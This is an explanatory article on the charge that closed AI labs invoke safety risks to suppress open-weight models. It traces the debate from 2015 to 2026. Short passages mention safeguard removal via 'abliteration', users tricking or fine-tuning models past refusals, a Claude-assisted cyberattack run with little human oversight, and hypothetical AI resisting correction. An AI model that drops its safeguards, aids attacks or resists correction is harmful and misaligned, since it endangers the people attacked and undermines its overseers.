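# The accusation that AI safety arguments are a pretext for suppressing open-weight models

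## Open weights, closed models and what the accusation claims

Since 2023, some open-source advocates, model developers, investors and academics have accused companies that sell access to AI systems of exaggerating the dangers of AI for commercial gain. The main targets are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Both companies warn policymakers about powerful AI models that anyone can download. The accusers say these warnings are a way to get cheaper rivals restricted. The machine-learning researchers Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun made well-known versions of the charge in autumn 2023. The charge returned in July 2026 when the Chinese model Kimi K3, which is free to download, came close to the best American systems at a fraction of the cost, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported.

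### What a download permits

The AI models in dispute each consist of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a much smaller program that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. During training, the developer shows the model many examples and adjusts the weights until the outputs serve the developer's objective. In a July 2024 report, the NTIA, a US government agency, described weights as the values that encode what a model has learned.

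Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can therefore run or change the model without asking the developer. Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on new data, can add a language or a specialist skill for far less money than training from scratch. The NTIA lists other techniques that need no new data, such as storing the weights at lower precision, removing some of them, or merging several models into one.

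The same access lets users remove safeguards. Developers train most models to refuse certain requests, but people who hold the weights can remove this behaviour through a procedure called "abliteration", which does not make the model more capable. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* found more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated" on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models.

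Models differ in how much of this their developers allow:

- A closed model is one whose weights stay private. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, is a current example. Customers send requests to Anthropic or to a licensed cloud company and get answers back, at $8 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent and $40 per million received, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).
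- An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not the developer publishes anything else. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in this way in November 2026. The state newspaper report People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) calls it the largest such model in the world.
- Open-source AI has to meet a stricter standard. Under the definition of the Open Source Initiative, the body that maintains the standard for open-source software, users must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. They must also get the code, the weights, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Olmo, from the American research institute Ai2, is the usual example; The ATOM Project, which campaigns for American open models,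 describes it as "fully open".

In ordinary use, the last two terms mean much the same thing. People's Daily notes that "open source", when applied to AI, mostly means open weights, and many people in this dispute use it that way. This loose usage has little effect on the argument about danger, because the weights alone are enough to run and alter a model. But it can mislead readers of political statements, since a speaker who defends "open source" may be defending a product that falls well short of the definition.

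The categories also don't divide neatly by company or country. Alibaba has published the weights of many of its Qwen models but not those of Qwen4-Max. OpenAI and Google both offer some open-weight models alongside their closed ones. Here, "closed lab" means a company whose main AI income comes from closed models. OpenAI and Anthropic fit this definition, while Google is a mixed case. Intermediate arrangements include giving the weights only to vetted researchers and releasing a model's components in stages to allow time for problems to emerge.

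### Recall, monitoring and price

Most of the dispute concerns three properties of an open-weight release. The first is that the developer cannot take it back. Anthropic can correct, restrict or retire Fable 5.2. Moonshot can stop offering Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own service, but it cannot reach the copies that other people have made. As Hedlin (2026) writes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, there is no "kill switch". If Hugging Face deleted the files, people who already had them could still pass them on. The French company Mistral AI once released a model, Mixtral 8x7B, over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls.

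This permanence has a practical limit. Some open-weight models run on a personal device, but the largest need the kind of hardware found in commercial data centres. The NTIA notes that this difference matters for legal measures such as takedown requests. A government could put pressure on a few dozen data-centre operators much more easily than on everyone with a laptop.

Second, the developer of an open-weight model cannot see what people do with it on their own machines. Hospitals and banks value that privacy, but it would also help somebody planning an attack. By contrast, every request to a closed model passes through machines that the company or its partners control. According to CBS News, this allowed Anthropic to discover that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons; the company banned the accounts and reported them. A closed lab can also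 vary the safeguards from one customer to another. Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer restrictions on cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic offers it only to organisations it has verified.

Safeguards on closed models can also fail. Users trick the models into giving forbidden answers, and the NTIA notes that some users have weakened safeguards by fine-tuning closed models through the developer's own service. The difference between open and closed models is one of degree, though the agency judged it significant.

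The third property is that anyone with suitable servers can sell access to an open-weight model. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) describes how cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft compete with specialist hosts to serve the same model, which pushes the price toward the cost of the computing. None of these hosts paid to train the model, but a closed lab has to recover the cost of training its own from what it charges. If a free model is nearly as good for a given task, the closed lab must lower its price or find customers who need the extra quality.

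Neither side seriously disputes these facts. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter defending open weights, concedes that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace. People worried about misuse see this loss of control as the danger, while the signatories see it as a large part of the benefit, because no single company can then decide who uses the technology or at what price.

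The accusation is so hard to settle because publishing the weights creates both the safety worry and the commercial threat. Almost any rule that relieves the worry by discouraging publication will also reduce the threat, so even if a lab's safety proposal would help its business, that is very little evidence of why the lab made it.

### The accusation and its four parts

In its strongest form, the accusation is that closed labs know downloadable models will make their prices collapse and, unable to compete on cost, have turned to governments for help. They warn of catastrophes they do not really expect. In the name of the public good, they propose licences, tests and liabilities that a rich company can afford but a developer who gives its model away cannot. According to the accusation, the labs would stop warning about open models if those models did not threaten their income.

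David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, has come close to making this accusation against Anthropic. In October 2025 he accused the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Freedom Bunker's sympathetic article *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) repeats the remark. Regulatory capture is regulation that comes to serve the firms it governs, in this case by burdening their competitors. Sacks was attacking Anthropic's whole approach to regulation, of which open weights are only a part. In May 2025 he had granted that loss of control and widespread job losses were legitimate worries. He objected that Anthropic exaggerated them beyond the evidence and had an "agenda" in doing so.

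Even this short charge contains several assertions, and they need different evidence. Four of them can be checked separately:

1. Interest: closed labs gain when governments restrict open weights.
2. Action: closed labs have asked governments for such restrictions.
3. Weak grounds: the evidence of risk does not justify the restrictions.
4. Motive: closed labs would not make the argument without the gain.

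The least contested part of the accusation is that closed labs have an interest in restricting open-weight models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) states that closed labs stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of those models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded a version of the point in a July 2026 post for the company, writing that a ban on American businesses using Chinese open-weight models "would protect US AI companies from competition". He added that this had never been his goal. He can consistently accept that the interest exists and deny that it is his motive.

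Whether the action claim is true depends on what counts as a restriction. Amodei says that Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open-weight models, but in the same post he asks for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. Sacks calls compulsory testing a "DMV for AI", after the American vehicle-licensing offices known for long queues, and predicts that it would lead to regulatory capture. The claim is true of Anthropic if any rule that could stop a release counts as a restriction, though the rule would also bind Anthropic's own models. If only bans count, the claim is false on Amodei's account. It makes sense to record exactly what each lab requested and whether an open-weight developer could comply, with a separate entry for each lab, since OpenAI and Google signed the industry letter defending open weights and Anthropic did not.

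Whether the grounds for restricting open weights are weak does not depend on what anyone at a closed lab believes. The usual measure is marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people can already do. The NTIA compares a release with closed models, with other technologies such as search engines, and with the weights already in circulation. The answer can also depend on the restriction, since evidence too weak to justify a ban may be enough to justify a required test.

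The accusation's remaining claim, that the safety arguments are a pretext, is about motive. A pretext is a stated reason that is not the real one, and the way to detect it is to ask whether the speaker would still make the argument with nothing to gain from it.

Suppose a firm sells access to a closed model, and a free rival has halved its sales. The founder asks the legislature for a licensing rule that the rival cannot meet. As evidence, she attaches a test in which a model answered questions about pathogens, but the test did not check whether a search engine would have done as well. The claims about interest, action and weak grounds are all true of her: her firm stands to gain, she has asked for the restriction, and her evidence does not justify it. The claim about motive is false, because ten years earlier, as an academic with nothing to sell, she published the same request for the same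 reason, and she would keep making it if the firm closed tomorrow. A cynical founder could have sent an identical letter, so only the earlier paper and what she would do without the firm distinguish her from one.

### Lying, bias and useful allies

People who make the accusation also differ in what they claim the labs' leaders believe. The strong version is that the leaders are lying and do not believe open weights are as dangerous as they claim. That is a serious charge against particular people, and it needs evidence about what they privately believe.

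A weaker version of the accusation accepts that the belief is sincere but holds that commercial interest has biased it. People who have staked a company on closed models may find the arguments against open ones more convincing than they otherwise would, and may examine them less carefully. The claim about motive can then be true even if nobody is lying, because they might never have formed the belief without the commercial stake. A lab may also sincerely believe in the danger but, among several policies that would address it, favour the one that hurts its rivals most.

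Two of the experts interviewed in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* describe mixed motives. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power, thinks that many of the safety views are "very genuinely held" but that commercial considerations also weigh heavily. Kristy Loke, a researcher on AI governance at King's College London, finds the timing of the labs' calls for slower development suspicious and attributes the calls to both safety concerns and "commercial anxiety". Mixed motives make the test harder to apply. If the safety concern alone would have been enough to prompt the argument, the argument was not a pretext, even though the speaker also welcomed the money.

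Another weak version of the accusation is aimed at people who have no stake in a closed lab. Campaigners and academics may press for limits on open weights out of conviction, and closed labs may profit if they succeed. The claim about motive is then false of the campaigners and academics. A critic can still fairly object that the resulting rules entrench large companies, because that objection is about the policy's effects and requires no view about anyone's honesty. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm that reviewed Anthropic's position, found the company's cybersecurity concerns credible but also said that restricting access may favour large AI companies.

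Whether a set of weights can help someone build a weapon does not depend on who issued the warning, so even a proven bad motive would not make a claim about risk false. Many defenders of open weights also have products to sell, and that does not make their claims false either.

The available evidence bears on the four claims unevenly:

| Kind of evidence | Claim it bears on |
|---|---|
| Public statements by the disputants | Motive, but weakly, since sincere and cynical speakers use the same words |
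| Documents written before there was a market to protect | Motive |
| Campaigns against particular releases | Action; also motive, where the campaigners had nothing to sell |
| Theoretical arguments about released weights | Weak grounds |
| Experiments on biological misuse | Weak grounds |
| Policy filings by closed labs | Action |
| Legal texts | Interest and action: whom the rules burden, and whether they match what the labs requested |
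| Government security tests | Weak grounds |
| Press reports of private lobbying | Action, as far as the reporters' sources are reliable |
| Market and ownership data | Interest, for closed labs and for the defenders of open weights |

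## What the disputants said in public in autumn 2023

The best-known versions of the accusation date from the last week of October 2023, when prominent AI researchers argued about it in public. Several of them were old friends. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun had shared the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for their work on neural networks. Andrew Ng had co-founded Google Brain, Google's deep-learning research group, and had taught Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, at Stanford. That same week, President Biden issued an executive order on AI on Monday 30 October, and the British government was due to open its AI Safety Summit on the Wednesday.

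The dispute was about extinction risk as much as open weights. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, had published a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it, according to TechNewsWorld's *AI Expert Claims Big Tech Using Fear of AI*.

### The exchange, day by day

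Ng published the first piece, *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, in his newsletter, The Batch, on 25 October. He wrote that he had sought out people who thought AI might cause human extinction and found their arguments "frustratingly vague". He accepted that many of them were sincere but said others had something to gain from fear, since speakers earn fees, nonprofits raise funds, and legislators attract campaign contributions. He then wrote that lobbyists for large firms, some of which would prefer not to compete with open source, were urging governments to require licences for large models.

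On 29 October, LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote on X in reply to the physicist Max Tegmark that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were "doing massive corporate lobbying" and attempting "a regulatory capture of the AI industry". He accused Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio of "giving ammunition" to lobbyists who wanted open AI research banned, and warned that a few companies would control AI if their campaigns succeeded. Tangermann quoted the post at length in *Godfather of AI Warns That Powerful Companies Are Seizing Control of It*. DailyAI quoted LeCun's prediction that these companies would come from China and the American West Coast and would control people's "entire digital diet".

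The Australian Financial Review published its interview with Ng the next day. Ng said that some large technology companies, which he did not name, would rather not compete with open source, "so they're creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". He called this fear "a weapon for lobbyists" who wanted laws that would badly damage open-source developers. He objected mainly to compulsory licensing, which he called a "massively, colossally dumb idea" (SiliconANGLE, *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction*, 2023). He did favour what he called thoughtful regulation.

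Hinton, who had resigned from Google in May, answered Ng on X and cited his resignation as evidence against the theory of "a big-tech conspiracy". "I left Google so that I could speak freely about the existential threat," he wrote. LeCun replied that Hinton and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" people who wanted to put AI research "under lock and key" and protect their own business by banning open research, code and models. Both posts appear in Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023).

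Hassabis responded in a CNBC interview on Tuesday 31 October, reported in NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over ‘fearmongering' claim*. "I pretty much disagree with most of those comments from Yann," he said. He denied that DeepMind wanted regulatory capture. He was worried about risks that were already visible, such as misinformation and bias. The next risk he described was misuse by bad actors, which he called a question about "proliferation of these systems and access to these systems". He also worried about risks further off, such as losing control of systems more capable than people.

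On the same Tuesday Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, released its *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which both Ng and LeCun had signed. The statement concedes that criminals can abuse open models and that badly prepared companies can misuse them, but it says the same of proprietary technology and argues that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. It calls the idea that only tight proprietary control can protect society "naive at best, dangerous at worst", and warns that hasty regulation of the wrong kind can concentrate power. It accuses nobody of bad faith, but a week later Mozilla's blog post *A Third Way on AI* (2023) said that some people were using the fear of existential risk to propose measures that would shut down open-source AI.

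Bengio was less involved. VentureBeat's *AI pioneers Hinton, Ng, LeCun, Bengio amp up x-risk debate* quotes a newspaper column from a few days earlier, in which he wrote that the risks were keeping him up at night, but it includes no direct reply from him to LeCun. By July 2024, each side was attributing the other's success to lobbyists. That month, Bengio's *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, published on his own site, mentioned his many debates with LeCun and complained of "powerful lobbies" working against regulation.

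### Errors in the press accounts

Some reports named the wrong people as the targets of LeCun's charges. The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future* named Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, where LeCun had named Amodei. It also said the post was directed at Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell, another computer scientist who has warned about AI. LeCun was writing to a fourth person, because a longer text of the post, reproduced in the forum thread *Regulate Us!*, lists the dissenters from academic opinion as "You, Yoshua, Geoff, and Stuart".

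The CNBC report correctly names the three executives but merges two accusations. Its reporter wrote that the executives were giving fuel to critics who want highly advanced AI banned. In his post, LeCun wrote that Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio were supplying ammunition for a ban on open research. He accused Hassabis of lobbying and addressed the phrase "your fear-mongering campaigns" to Tegmark's side. CNBC's headline, which described Hassabis as hitting back over a "fearmongering" claim, therefore had him answering a charge that LeCun had made against other people.

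Business Insider summarised Ng's view in his interview as "Big Tech is lying about some AI risks", and VentureBeat put the word "lying" in quotation marks as if it were his. Neither outlet quotes a sentence of Ng's that contains the word, which matters because lying is the most serious version of the charge. LeCun first remarked that at least one Big Tech company, meaning Meta, was "not lying about AI existential risk", which suggests that others were. He then added, "Lying is a big word that I haven't used."

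### What Ng alleged and what LeCun alleged

Ng accused large tech companies of creating fear because they did not want to compete with open source. This comes close to the strongest form of the claim about motive, since companies with that reason would stop raising these fears if the competition disappeared. But he named no companies, so nobody could check the accusation. The phrase "large tech companies" also does not fit the most obvious candidates well. OpenAI and Anthropic were young firms, though Microsoft had invested in OpenAI, and Google and Amazon in Anthropic. Meta was clearly a large tech company, but it was publishing the weights of its Llama models.

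LeCun accused three named executives of lobbying, which can leave a record in filings and testimony. He was fairly generous about their beliefs. VentureBeat quotes him as saying that some tech leaders were "genuinely worried about existential risk". He thought they were mistaken and prone to exaggeration, and that they had a superiority complex which led them to consider AI acceptable in their own hands but not in the public's. If he was right, the claim that their motive was commercial fails for those leaders, because executives who distrust the public with a powerful technology would want to restrict it whether or not they sold any. But LeCun was not consistent about this, and in his reply to Hinton he referred to people protecting their business.

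He treated Hinton and Bengio as honest people whose warnings served other people's interests. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, argued similarly in a post that Business Insider quoted, calling the belief in existential risk a "quasi-religious ideology" that Big Tech was using to promote its products and strengthen its position. Ala Shaabana, co-founder of the Opentensor Foundation, which works on open AI, was blunter, saying "It's all PR" in an interview with TechNewsWorld.

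These differences determine which replies are relevant. Evidence that Hinton is sincere would count against Shaabana's version of the charge but not against LeCun's, because LeCun had already assumed that Hinton was sincere.

### How far the replies succeed

Hinton's resignation is stronger evidence than most of what the disputants said that week, because he gave up a job to speak more freely. People who repeat their employer's position for the salary don't usually do that. Bengio had even weaker corporate ties. Fortune (2023) noted that he was the only one of the three laureates who had not taken a job with a tech giant. The two men's examples show that people don't express fear of extinction from AI simply because technology companies pay them to.

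Ng had not used the word "conspiracy", which was Hinton's description of his position. Ng's letter of the previous week accepted that many worried people were sincere. A company can take up an honest scientist's warning for commercial reasons, and Hinton's departure from Google does not show why Altman, Hassabis or Amodei gave their own warnings.

Hinton could also have pointed to a policy paper from the previous week, in which he, Bengio and 22 other academics and experts proposed that companies and governments spend a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety. VentureBeat mentions the proposal without connecting it to the accusation. It would have cost the closed labs a great deal, so on that point at least the scientists were not asking for what the companies wanted. The proposal doesn't show that the scientists were right about open weights, and companies could still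 profit from some of their other recommendations.

SiliconANGLE counts 375 signatories to the May 2023 extinction statement besides Altman, including academics and computer scientists as well as business leaders. That many names make it hard to accept LeCun's description of Tegmark, Hinton, Bengio and Russell as "singular-but-vocal exceptions" among academics, at least on extinction. The statement doesn't mention open weights or propose a licence or a law, so it isn't evidence of the signatories' views on open weights. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed both the extinction statement and Mozilla's defence of openness, and the two positions are compatible. Signing committed the three executives to very little, and a cynic in their position would have signed just as readily.

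Hassabis's denial is also weak evidence, since people deny such accusations whether or not they are true. His remark about access is more informative. He accepted that AI safety includes the question of who can obtain powerful systems, so he could not claim that his concerns were irrelevant to open weights. According to the CNBC report, DeepMind was also closely informing the British government's approach before the summit. Together, these facts give LeCun's complaint about influence some basis, whatever Hassabis's reasons were, though neither is a request for restrictions.

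### The accusers had interests too

When LeCun made his charge, he worked for Meta, which had its own commercial reasons to publish weights, and in the same exchange he held the company up as the honest exception. The Decoder defends him by arguing that one of the most respected researchers in the field could choose his employer, so his statements should reflect his beliefs, and that he may have started Meta's open-source strategy himself. This defence is plausible, but Hassabis and Amodei could give it too, since they also could have worked elsewhere and did much to set their companies' strategies. If a Google DeepMind salary makes a warning suspect, a Meta salary makes a reassurance equally suspect. Commenters in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI safety*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, drew the same parallel and suggested that money might be blinding LeCun, though one of them added that this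 was no excuse for ignoring his arguments.

Ng also had a business in the field. He signed the Mozilla statement as a representative of AI Fund, which builds and backs AI start-ups. As an example of the harm done by exaggerated fear, he cited schoolchildren who were put off careers in AI. They were taking courses by Kira Learning, a company in the AI Fund portfolio, and he disclosed the connection in the letter.

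The Mozilla list is mixed, much like the extinction statement's. Its leading names include three people from Mistral AI, two from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and one from the venture capital firm a16z, all of whom had commercial reasons to favour openness. They also include the Nobel peace laureate Maria Ressa, the Wikipedia founder Jimmy Wales and many university researchers. The full list grew to 1,821 signatures. It would be unfair to dismiss the academics on it because people from Mistral also signed, and the same reasoning applies to the academics who signed the extinction statement alongside Altman.

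One of Mistral's signatories, Cédric O, had been a French government minister before he joined the company. When the dispute resumed in late November, Marcus, a cognitive scientist who wanted the European Union to regulate generative AI, observed in *Hinton vs LeCun vs Ng vs Tegmark vs O* that O had arguably reversed his position on regulation. If so, O changed his view after changing employers, the opposite of Hinton's case, though he may have had good reasons. Marcus urged readers to tell officials that they didn't want big tech to run the world, while LeCun had used nearly the same fear to argue against regulation.

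### Ng and LeCun after 2023

In mid-November Ng weakened his own case in a letter in The Batch, *Keep Open Source Free!* (2023). He repeated that some companies, nonprofits and individuals were exaggerating the risks and so giving legislators "cover" to hamper open source. But he had since talked to senior American officials, and he sensed that few of them considered extinction a realistic risk; the topic tended to make them roll their eyes. They worried about disinformation, and one faction wanted to slow open releases to keep the technology from foreign adversaries.

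If Ng read those officials correctly, stories about extinction were an ineffective way to lobby Washington, and some of the pressure on open weights came from officials' own concerns about rival states rather than from closed labs. He thought the European Union took extinction more seriously, so such stories may have worked better there.

By Halloween 2024, Andrew Ng had a longer list of incentives for warning about AI. In The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, he said outright that companies training large models had pushed governments to burden their competitors, including developers of open weights. He also described entrepreneurs who impress investors by calling their product dangerous, on the theory that anything able to destroy the world must be worth a lot. Some of his explanations involve no dishonesty. In these, people give a mild warning, receive attention and praise, and then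 give a stronger one. Having taken a public position, they also feel obliged to stay consistent. A sincere belief could grow out of rewards in this way, and the same explanation applies equally well to people who are rewarded for saying that AI is safe.

He then declined to apply the list to anyone. "Ultimately the motivations that underlie any specific person's actions are hard to guess," he wrote, adding that he preferred to argue about a policy's effects.

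LeCun, by contrast, became more personal. While still at Meta, he wrote on Threads that Amodei was a "doomer" who nevertheless kept working on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. According to The Decoder's *Meta AI chief scientist LeCun's latest comment reveals deep industry split*, he saw only two explanations, that Amodei was either "intellectually dishonest and/or morally corrupt" or had a huge superiority complex. This leaves out Anthropic's own explanation, that others will build powerful AI anyway and it is better to have safety-minded developers among the leaders. That reasoning is convenient for Anthropic and may be wrong, but a person can hold it honestly.

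In November 2025 LeCun made the charge against Anthropic after the company reported that hackers, whom it judged to be working for the Chinese state, had used Claude to carry out a cyberattack with almost no human oversight. Chris Murphy, a US senator, responded to the report by calling for tougher regulation of AI. LeCun told him that companies like Anthropic were frightening people with dubious studies so that open-source models would be "regulated out of existence", a phrase he had already used in October 2023. LeCun was reportedly preparing to leave Meta at the time, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*.

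Anthropic gave a different reason for publishing, which was to help others strengthen their defences. It said its staff had already detected the campaign, banned the accounts and notified affected organisations. The attackers had used Anthropic's own closed model, so the report would be an odd way to argue against open ones. A reader could easily conclude that keeping weights private had failed to prevent a serious attack.

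This objection does not disprove LeCun's suspicion. Anthropic could detect the attackers and cut off their access because its model is closed, so a frightened legislator might write monitoring requirements that only closed labs can meet. It is reasonable to worry that Murphy might use the report this way. But to show that Anthropic published it for that purpose, LeCun would need evidence of the company's intentions, such as a proposal aimed at open models and tied to the incident.

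### Reading motives from public statements

Most of this exchange doesn't show whether the speakers were sincere. Hassabis would have denied wanting regulatory capture even if he did want it, and LeCun might have praised openness only because Meta was paying him.

Remarks are better evidence of what a speaker believes when they weaken the speaker's own case. In 2023 LeCun conceded that some of his opponents were genuinely worried, though calling them all liars would have made his case simpler. In his talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio credited open-weight models with speeding up safety research, including his own group's, and with helping to share power. Someone who wanted only to frighten people about open weights would have little reason to volunteer these benefits. This suggests that Bengio is honest, but it has no bearing on whether he is right about the dangers.

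The executives at the centre of the accusation revealed much less in 2023. Altman and Amodei barely feature in the exchange except as targets, and Hassabis did little more than deny the accusation. All three already ran organisations with closed models to protect, so even a candid explanation would have come after they had a commercial interest in the argument. What they and their colleagues wrote before they had anything to sell is better evidence of whether they would have made the argument without that interest.

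## Worries about openness recorded before there was a market

Closed labs can reply, without relying on what anyone said in 2023, that people worried about open release long before there was money in preventing it. Documents from 2015 to 2019 give this considerable support. In those years, OpenAI was not yet selling access to any model, and Anthropic did not exist. But the same documents also record early commercial reasons for secrecy.

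### Alexander's essay and the email it prompted

OpenAI launched in December 2015 as a nonprofit that promised to share its work. Sam Altman, its co-chair with Elon Musk, told the journalist Steven Levy that "anything the group develops will be available to everyone". Within a week Scott Alexander, a blogger who had no AI company, argued against the plan in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) on Slate Star Codex.

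Alexander imagined a race between two developers. Dr. Good will test his AI until he is confident it is safe, while Dr. Amoral wants only to finish first. Dr. Amoral wins any fair race, because skipping the tests saves years. The hope had been that the best researchers would all join Dr. Good and give him a lead. But if Dr. Good publishes his findings, Dr. Amoral can download them and switch on the finished system while Dr. Good is still testing, so the most careless person in the world determines how soon it is used.

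The argument assumes a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from well below human ability to far above it too quickly for anyone to react. It also assumes that very capable systems will be hard to control and may resist correction. Alexander conceded that if progress is slow and control is easy, openness has a real benefit, because it prevents anyone from gaining too much power by owning the only AI. He thought this benefit far too small to justify a risk of extinction, partly because governments have restrained monopolies before.

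Someone more afraid of concentrated power than Alexander could accept his reasoning about the race and still weigh the two dangers differently. Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, answered Alexander by calling for open-source AI and for public opposition to secret, large-scale AI projects, so arguments for and against openness were both on record by 2016.

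On 2 January 2016 Demis Hassabis of DeepMind sent Musk a link to Alexander's essay and warned that open-sourcing AI was no "panacea" and might increase the risk to the world. Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders, and Ilya Sutskever replied within the hour. Hassabis's name is blacked out in earlier published copies but appears in a court document reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026).

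Sutskever restated Alexander's argument and concluded that it would "make sense to start being less open" as OpenAI got closer to building AI. He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

OpenAI (2024) published the exchange to defend itself against a lawsuit in which Musk accused it of becoming a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft (quoted in Fortune, 2024). The main text of OpenAI's post cut the quotation short, omitting Sutskever's statement that sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term for recruitment purposes". Simon Willison's Weblog (2024) quoted the full passage a day later.

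The missing clause shows that openness served OpenAI's interests in 2016 because it attracted researchers. Sutskever gave a safety reason for secrecy when secrecy would have made hiring harder, and he gave it in private, not to legislators. That is much better evidence of sincerity than a public denial. But the clause also shows that OpenAI's public enthusiasm for sharing was partly a hiring tactic, which is a reason to doubt that its public explanations are complete.

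OpenAI's leaders had reservations about openness even before Alexander wrote. In an email of 20 November 2015, collected in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Altman proposed bylaws that would require board approval to release any technology that might endanger humanity. He did not mention this exception when he promised Levy that everything would be available.

Hassabis's part in the exchange means that the essay and Sutskever's email are not independent evidence, since one prompted the other. It also means that one of the first people to press the safety argument on OpenAI was running its chief rival. AI labs were already competing for researchers, even if they were not yet competing for customers. Three weeks before the exchange, Altman had told Musk that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to OpenAI's new staff. Becoming less open would have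 made OpenAI less attractive to those researchers. Nothing in the email suggests that Hassabis was thinking of this, and he may simply have believed the argument.

### Bostrom's case for some kinds of openness

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, treated the question more carefully. His paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016) is about whether openness is good for the world as a whole. He circulated it as a technical report, and the journal *Global Policy* accepted it for publication in 2017.

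He distinguishes several kinds of openness, since a developer can be open about some things and not others, including its source code, science, data, safety techniques, goals and the capabilities of its systems. He concludes that more openness looks mostly beneficial to society in the short term, but that its long-term effects are complex.

The right degree of openness may depend partly on whose welfare counts. Openness tends to speed up research, and people alive today gain if the benefits of AI arrive within their lifetimes. Someone who gives equal weight to all future generations has less reason to hurry and more reason to avoid a catastrophe that would deprive those generations of everything.

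The central worry is that openness could leave a leading project too little time for safety work. Suppose one project is a year ahead of its rivals and plans to spend six months of that lead on safety tests. If it has published its code and science, the rivals may be only weeks behind, and six months of testing would let them win. Bostrom warns, in the passage of the abstract quoted in O'Reilly's *Four short links* (May 2016), that openness about code, science and possibly capabilities could tighten competition around the time advanced AI arrives, so that a project might be unable to both win the race and take precautions.

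Openness about safety measures and goals is desirable by both standards. A rival that copies a safety technique becomes less dangerous, and outsiders who know what a project is trying to build can object to it. So Bostrom's paper doesn't support a lab that keeps everything secret. Openness can also be good business. In an extract kept by tophsnotes, he points out that a software firm may give its product away to increase demand for its consulting and support.

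Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, reported disagreement about openness both within the AI safety community and outside it, and thought people had good reason to fear a concentration of power.

### GPT-2 and the decision to withhold weights

These arguments were about hypothetical machines until 14 February 2019, when OpenAI applied the idea to a model it had built. GPT-2 was a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (individual weights), trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. OpenAI released a much smaller version and a technical paper but withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset (*Better language models and their implications*, 2019).

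OpenAI gave malicious use as its reason: misleading news articles, impersonation, fake or abusive posts on social media, spam and phishing. It did not list a hard takeoff or loss of control, so its argument differed from the one in Sutskever's email, although both led to the same policy. OpenAI linked the decision to its 2018 Charter, in which it had predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing. It called the decision an experiment, said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", and admitted that other researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped to gain time for discussion.

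Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark put their names to the announcement, which made a safety argument for withholding weights, before they helped found Anthropic.

Critics mostly attacked the reasoning and the procedure. The digital-rights group EFF complained that OpenAI had published a list of general risks instead of a rigorous assessment, and had let journalists but not academics try the full model. OpenAI had also borrowed the phrase "responsible disclosure" from computer security, where researchers keep a flaw secret until the maker has fixed it. EFF objected that no maker could fix fake news and that OpenAI had set no date for release. It feared that large private labs, which already had reasons to keep their work secret, would start to consider withholding it acceptable. This is close to the later accusation, but EFF was predicting what other companies would do and did not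 accuse anyone of bad faith.

In The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), the Stanford researcher Hugh Zhang distinguished two kinds of dangerous technology. He argued that governments have to restrict access to atom bombs because knowing about them protects no one, whereas knowing about Photoshop protects people because they stop trusting photographs. He put GPT-2 with Photoshop and concluded that publicity was the better defence. The teaching group fast.ai also set out a case for release in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), but declined to say whether OpenAI had been wrong. OpenAI's decision to withhold the full model had outside defenders too. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* answered the Photoshop comparison by saying that fake media had never been so easy to make.

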